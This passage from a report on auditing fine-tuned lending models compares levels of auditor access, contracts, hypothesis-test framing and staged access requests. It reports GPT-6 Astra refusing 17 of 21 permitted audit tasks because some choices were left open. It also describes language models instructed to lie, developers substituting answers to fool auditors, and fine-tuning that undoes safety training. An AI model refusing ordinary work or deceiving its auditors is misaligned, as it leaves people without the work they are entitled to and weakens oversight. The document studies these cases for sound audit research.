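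Embedded evaluators may also become reluctant to criticise a company that can end their access. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* contrasts a few embedded evaluators who see a great deal with many outside auditors who are more independent but see less. The Upstart agreement reduced this conflict of interest by requiring good cause for dismissal.

| Arrangement | Depth of access | Independence | Right to publish | Cost to the company |
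|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted interface | Decisions, sometimes scores | High if the auditor has other funding | Depends on the contract | Low |
| OpenAI's outside inquiry | Seven questions; no queries to the main model | Outside researchers with an agreed scope | OpenAI could redact anything non-public | Six days of access to its offices |
| Court-ordered reviewer | What the reviewer needs to check compliance | High; a court settles disputes over disclosure | Depends on the court order | Fees and staff time |
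| Upstart's monitor | Applicant data, a copy of the model and tests in Upstart's systems | Upstart paid, but needed good cause to dismiss it | Final say on reports, but no specific results in public | Up to $1.75 million |
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to an employee's | Outside employer, but daily contact with the company | No veto; narrow redactions | Staff time and security risk |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Varies with the agreed scope | Outside employers | Redactions and requests for delay | Staff time and security risk |

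Under Upstart's terms, a public report on the example lender could not have mentioned its 8-point approval gap. A better contract would let the lender remove the text template or the adapter's weights from a report, but not the size of a gap, its margin of error or a description of the auditor's access. It would also limit any delay in publication to a fixed number of days, name someone outside both organisations to settle disputes about what is secret, and require the auditor to mark every redaction.

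## Matching access to the audit question

A lender willing to negotiate will ask why the auditor needs each kind of access. Researchers disagree about how much access an audit requires, but part of the disagreement disappears once the auditor specifies the audit question.

### Two positions on black-box access

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit. An auditor can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs and has to guess which ones matter, so they can miss rare failures. They also can't examine the parts of a system separately. For example, if a filter blocks a model's worst answers, the auditor sees only what gets through. A developer who knows the tests can adjust the model's answers to them without correcting the underlying fault. Outputs alone also give little guidance on how to fix a problem.

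They illustrate the advantage of white-box access with a chatbot that might tailor its answers to a user's politics. Queries can produce examples of tailoring, but failing to find any is only weak evidence that the chatbot doesn't do it. The auditor would have stronger evidence if no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether the user had revealed conservative or liberal views. The argument is sound, but auditors will rarely be able to use it to clear a lender, because loan applications usually contain some information about group membership, and a classifier will tend to detect it in the model's activations.

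Cen and Alur argue that black-box access is the minimum an auditor needs. They compare four things a company could show an auditor: the training data, the training procedure, the model's design without its weights, and the trained model. Only the trained model gives direct evidence of how the system behaves, because the same data, procedure or design can produce models that differ in accuracy and fairness. Querying the trained model also reveals little about trade secrets, can be done before launch, and lets the auditor reuse a test after the company changes the model.

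Cen and Alur add that a model is easier to test this way than a hiring department, whose staff could hide their preferences from an auditor. But a provider can give an auditor different answers from those it gives customers, so Cen and Alur go too far when they say a model's answers are sure to match its behaviour in use. They themselves list protection against manipulation as future work.

Black-box access can be both "insufficient" and a "necessary minimum", and the two papers agree on a good deal. Cen and Alur accept that queries cannot reveal a developer's intentions or show whether it followed good practice, and that deeper access may reveal more about how to correct a fault. Casper and colleagues accept that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive with white-box ones, and they call white-box and outside-the-box access "necessary but not sufficient" for rigour.

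Casper and colleagues want more access whenever an audit calls for more scrutiny, whereas Cen and Alur start with queries and add only the access a particular test needs, partly because auditors can't tailor a procedure to every system and still audit at scale.

Much of this difference comes from the problems they address. The strongest evidence for white-box access concerns rare failures, such as those caused by inputs designed to make a model misbehave. An auditor with the weights can calculate which changes to an input push the model towards a failure, instead of searching by trial and error. An approval gap, by contrast, is an average over ordinary applicants, so an auditor can measure it with a large enough sample. Discrimination can take either form. If the example lender's model refused people only when their bank statements mentioned one place of worship, the average would hardly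 change, and an auditor who did not think to test for this would miss it.

### Who has to prove what

Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test to decide how much access to add. The auditor states the rule, such as a gap of at most 5 points, the acceptable risk of a false alarm, and whether to presume that the company complies. The auditor can then use a model of how the data arise to work out what evidence the test needs.

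When the evidence is inconclusive, the result of an audit depends on whether the auditor presumes compliance or a violation. With 1,000 applicants per group, the example lender's gap is 8 points, give or take 4.3, so the true gap could plausibly be within the 5-point limit. An auditor who presumes compliance would therefore pass the lender. One who presumes a violation would fail it on the same records, because they do not show that the gap is within the limit.

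The auditor's presumption also affects how many records a lender will hand over. The lender gains by supplying few if the auditor presumes compliance, and many if the auditor presumes a violation. In the second case, a lender with true approval rates of 60% and 57% for two groups would need records on about 9,500 applicants per group for an 80% chance of showing that the gap is below 5 points.

New York City's rules for hiring tools call for enough data to make the audit statistically significant, but do not specify whether the audit should presume compliance or noncompliance. Cen and Alur point out that a test that presumes compliance can never produce a statistically significant finding of compliance, so an employer with a fair tool could keep collecting data forever.

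### Trading access for data

In November 2026, Cen and two colleagues measured what deeper access is worth in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*. A neural network plays the auditor. The researchers train it on cases for which they know the right answer, test it on new ones, and vary three resources together:

- access, from the bare decision to the score and then the hidden layers (the layers between input and output), starting with the one nearest the output;
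- data, meaning the number of queries or recorded answers;
- computing power, which they represent by the size of the auditor network.

The auditor is trained 64 times for each combination of access depth and number of queries, and contour lines connect the combinations that perform equally well. If a line connects deep access and few queries to shallow access and many queries, an auditor can make up for shallower access with more queries.

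In the first task, the auditor had to estimate the approval gap of small classifiers. The researchers trained 1,650 of these on artificial data, rewarding or penalizing unequal treatment in most of them to get a wide range of gaps. Raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points, as long as the auditor network had at least about 10,000 parameters. Deeper access cut it by only 1 to 3 points. The researchers' explanation is that a gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs already contain the information the auditor needs.

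A larger auditor network cut the error by 2 to 10 points, but this probably exaggerates the importance of computing power. The network had to learn from examples how to estimate a gap, and at 100 queries its input was 5,450 numbers. A network limited to 10,000 parameters could therefore have only two units per layer. A human auditor subtracts one approval rate from the other, which takes almost no computing power.

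The second task was to detect altered answers. A dishonest developer returned the model's response to a different input, chosen to resemble the original and to have a similarly confident score but the opposite decision. The auditor had to distinguish these responses from honest ones across 1,500 small classifiers. When the auditor saw only decisions, it did no better than chance (an AUC of about 0.50), regardless of the number of queries. On average, adding the logit raised the AUC by 0.08, the last hidden layer by a further 0.06 and the first hidden layer by 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. When the auditor had more than decisions, more queries helped up to about 100 per classifier.

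The auditor needed less access when the developer was less careful. When the developer substituted the most similar input that had the opposite decision, the auditor could detect the substitution almost perfectly from the logit alone. These inputs lay close to the cut-off, so their logits were unusually near zero.

The chance result applies only to an auditor who has the developer's answers and cannot compare them with real applicants' decisions. Hidden-layer activations also help only if the developer does not forge them too. The simulated developer passed on the activations for the substituted input unchanged. The researchers expect forging several layers to be harder than changing a decision, but did not test this.

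In the third task, the auditor had to tell whether a language model's reply was a lie. The replies came from four open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, which had either told the truth or followed an instruction to deceive. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the auditor's AUC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. With that one layer and 100 recorded replies, the auditor reached an AUC of 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 it reached with 3,000 replies and no hidden layers. With both the layer and 3,000 replies, it reached 0.98.

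The results transferred poorly to new kinds of lie, such as a model denying that it knows the answer when a user states a harmful purpose. With all layers and the most data, the average AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for one kind of lie, detection was near chance for two of the models. Beyond a certain point, extra training data usually made the transfer slightly worse. An auditor who trains a bias detector on deliberately biased lending models could have the same trouble with biases that arise naturally, though this study didn't test that.

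### How far the results apply to lending

The fairness task differs greatly from the example lender's case. Its classifiers took five numerical inputs, one of which was group membership, while the lender's model reads text that may contain scattered signs of it. None of the classifiers was a fine-tuned language model. The task also used very few queries. With 50 applicants from each group, the standard error of the example lender's gap would be about 10 points, larger than the gap itself.

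In these tasks, the auditor never had the weights to train further or the original training data, and never had to explain why a gap existed. The results therefore support relying on outputs to measure a gap, but they do not apply to searching for a fairer model. Other audit methods might also do better with the same resources.

The small benefit of deeper access can be consistent with the finding by Pitsiorlas and colleagues that logits cut the number of queries by a factor of 2.5 to 3.5, because the two studies measured different things. The error of an estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of queries, so reducing it from 5 points to 3 by adding queries would take (5/3)², or about 2.8, times as many. A gain of 2 points from deeper access can therefore save most of the queries. The logit test also compared average logits rather than approval rates. If queries are easy to run,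 the auditor can run more of them instead of requesting deeper access. If the lender limits them, scores are worth requesting.

### An AI auditor without the weights

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, tested whether an AI system could carry out a routine audit of a medical model. They simulated 20,000 patients with bleeding around the brain and trained a small, 209-weight network to predict who would die within a month. In the training data, they under-recorded deaths among women farmers over 65, who made up about 4% of patients, as might happen if families took dying relatives home. The network learned this error, and its predicted odds of death for these women were about a fifth of those from a network trained on correct labels.

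The auditor was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could run calculations. It had to find any group whose predicted risk differed from what the patients' other characteristics implied. It found the right group in all six runs, three with the weights and three with only the network's predictions, and identified the group's boundaries almost exactly. In six runs on the network with correct labels, it raised one false alarm, in a run with the weights.

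The ability to run calculations and the instructions made more difference than access to the weights. When GPT-6 Astra had the weights in its prompt but could not run calculations, it declined 17 of 21 audit and repair tasks, usually because the request left some choice open. Adding a paragraph that told it to make a reasonable choice and continue ended the refusals, but the model then found the group in only two of three runs.

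A simple program that searched combinations of characteristics also found the group, in under a second, although it put the age boundary at 70. Liu and Yang designed that program knowing what kind of group to look for, whereas GPT-6 Astra designed its own search.

Correcting the network required access to the weights, and GPT-6 Astra did less well at it. Even when it knew which group to correct and could run calculations, it also shifted other patients' predictions by more than the task allowed. A short program did slightly better than GPT-6 Astra.

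Six successes out of six are compatible with a true success rate as low as 61%. The audited network had 11 inputs, few enough to search systematically, while a loan application in free text can vary in countless ways. A network could also have learned the same pattern from correct data, if women farmers over 65 really had died less often. Neither its predictions nor its weights would show whether the data were correct, so the auditor would need the hospital's records. Similarly, an auditor who finds that a lending model gives one group unusually low default risks needs payment histories to find out whether the lender mislabelled that group's defaults.

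### The access each question needs

The table gives the least access with which an auditor can answer each question about a fine-tuned lending model.

| Question | Minimum access | What stays unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Do approval rates differ? | Decision records with recorded or estimated group membership, or reliable totals for each group | Why they differ, and whether the lender can justify it |
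| Does the characteristic change a decision? | Black-box access to the whole deployed system, for paired applications | Effects of proxies and of signals the auditor did not vary; intent |
| Did fine-tuning cause it? | Black-box access to the fine-tuned model and its exact base model | Which loans, labels or settings caused it |
| Is there a fairer alternative? | Loan data, base model, training code and the ability to retrain, which the lender can provide on its own servers | That none exists, if the search finds none; how much accuracy the law expects the lender to give up |
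| Would the result survive changes? | For a change already made, black-box access to the new version; for possible changes, permission to alter the prompt and train the model further | The effect of changes nobody tried |
| Is this the deployed model? | The decision log with exact inputs, and a way to run them through the audited copy | Decisions missing from the log; rare mismatches; later changes |

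The law determines which questions matter most. The second question is central under ECOA as the CFPB now reads it, while the first and fourth matter more in the EU or in a US housing case.

An auditor with the adapter and the base model still needs decision records to measure the approval gap, so deeper access does not automatically answer simpler questions. A small gap on one measure can also hide a large gap on another. Pitsiorlas and colleagues trained one model to equalise the rates of favourable predictions for men and women. Its gap on that measure was only 0.4 points, but its equal opportunity gap was 32.3 points.

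Some rows of the table have stronger evidence than others. The fairness experiments support using outputs to measure a gap, but nobody has run a comparable experiment on the search for a fairer alternative. The row on that search is based mainly on the point that one dataset can produce many different models.

Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples almost completely undid a model's safety training. This is another reason to repeat the tests on every new adapter added after the audit. If an internal signal of race affects decisions only when an auditor amplifies it, auditors can use it to choose which changes to try, but not to predict what a new adapter will do.

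No row in the table requires the auditor to read activations. Activations can still help the auditor decide what to test, although in *AuditBench* the best black-box tool found hidden behaviours about as often as the best tool that used the model's internals. Casper and colleagues could fairly object that the table assumes the auditor knows which characteristics and signals to vary. If a harmful rule might depend on an unusual detail, an auditor with access to the weights has a better chance of finding it.

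### A staged request to the example lender

The auditor can ask for access in stages and give a reason for each. Before the first stage, the lender should agree to keep copies of the adapter, the exact base model, the text template, the training data and the decision logs. Keeping these copies discloses nothing and lets the audit continue after a routine update.

1. **Decision records.** The lender supplies a year of applications with the default probability, the decision, any change by a reviewer and the information needed to estimate group membership. The auditor measures the approval gap.
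2. **A test channel.** The auditor sends 1,500 paired applications through the whole system, and replays 300 logged decisions from each group to check that the audited copy matches the one in use. This stage goes ahead even if approval rates are equal, because a bias against one group's names can cancel out an advantage elsewhere.
3. **The base model.** If the decisions that flip favour one group, the auditor runs the same pairs through the fine-tuned model and the base model.
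4. **Training data and retraining.** If fine-tuning added to the bias, or if a gap remains that the lender may have to justify, the auditor examines the loans and labels, looks for proxies and searches for a fairer version. The work takes place on the lender's servers.
5. **Activations and further training.** If the cause is still unclear, or the lender expects to change its prompt or adapter often, the auditor tests the model's internals and tries out likely changes.

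At the example lender, names probably account for only a small part of the 8-point gap, so the auditor should go on to the fourth stage whatever the comparison with the base model shows.

A small lender with no gap and no imbalance in the paired test could stop after the second stage, without showing the auditor the adapter or the training data.

Each pause between stages gives the lender a chance to delay or to change its model, so the two sides should agree on deadlines, and on the results that trigger each stage, before anyone sees the records. If the lender refuses a later stage, the auditor should report that stage's question as unanswered rather than count the refusal as a pass.

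### What the audit report must disclose about access

Casper and colleagues stress that readers cannot interpret an audit without knowing what the auditor could see. Published evaluations often leave this out. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) examined 20 reports on advanced AI models from 2023 to 2025 and scored each from 0 to 2 on how fully it described the evaluators' access and resources. The average was 0.35. Thirteen reports gave no information about access, and seven gave the minimum. Reporting on how companies chose and paid the evaluators scored even lower, averaging 0.15. These scores measure only disclosure, so a report with a low score may still describe a careful evaluation.

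Staufer and colleagues recommend that evaluators also state what would make their findings obsolete, such as substantial fine-tuning or a new use for the model. For a fine-tuned lending model, the report should disclose:

- **The request.** What the auditor asked for, what the lender supplied and when, and what it refused.
- **The system.** The base model release, adapter, numerical precision, text template and cut-off, whether the auditor tested the live system or a copy, and how the auditor checked that they matched.
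- **The queries.** How many the auditor sent, whether the replies contained decisions or scores, and any limit on queries, time or computing power.
- **The records.** Who selected them, what the lender removed, how the auditor determined group membership, and which analyses the lender's own staff ran.
- **The lender's knowledge.** Whether it knew the tests in advance or could tell audit queries from real applications.
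- **The contract.** Who chose and paid the auditor, who could end the work, and what the lender could redact or delay.
- **The limits.** The smallest difference each test could have detected, the questions that remain open for lack of access, and the changes that would require a new audit.

Suppose the example lender had refused the fourth stage. The auditor could write that the lender supplied a year of decision records and allowed 1,500 paired applications but withheld its training data, and that the auditor estimated group membership from names and addresses. The auditor would report the 8-point gap and the 40–18 split in the paired test, with their margins of error, and state that the audit could not establish whether particular loans or labels had caused the bias or whether the lender could have used a fairer model.
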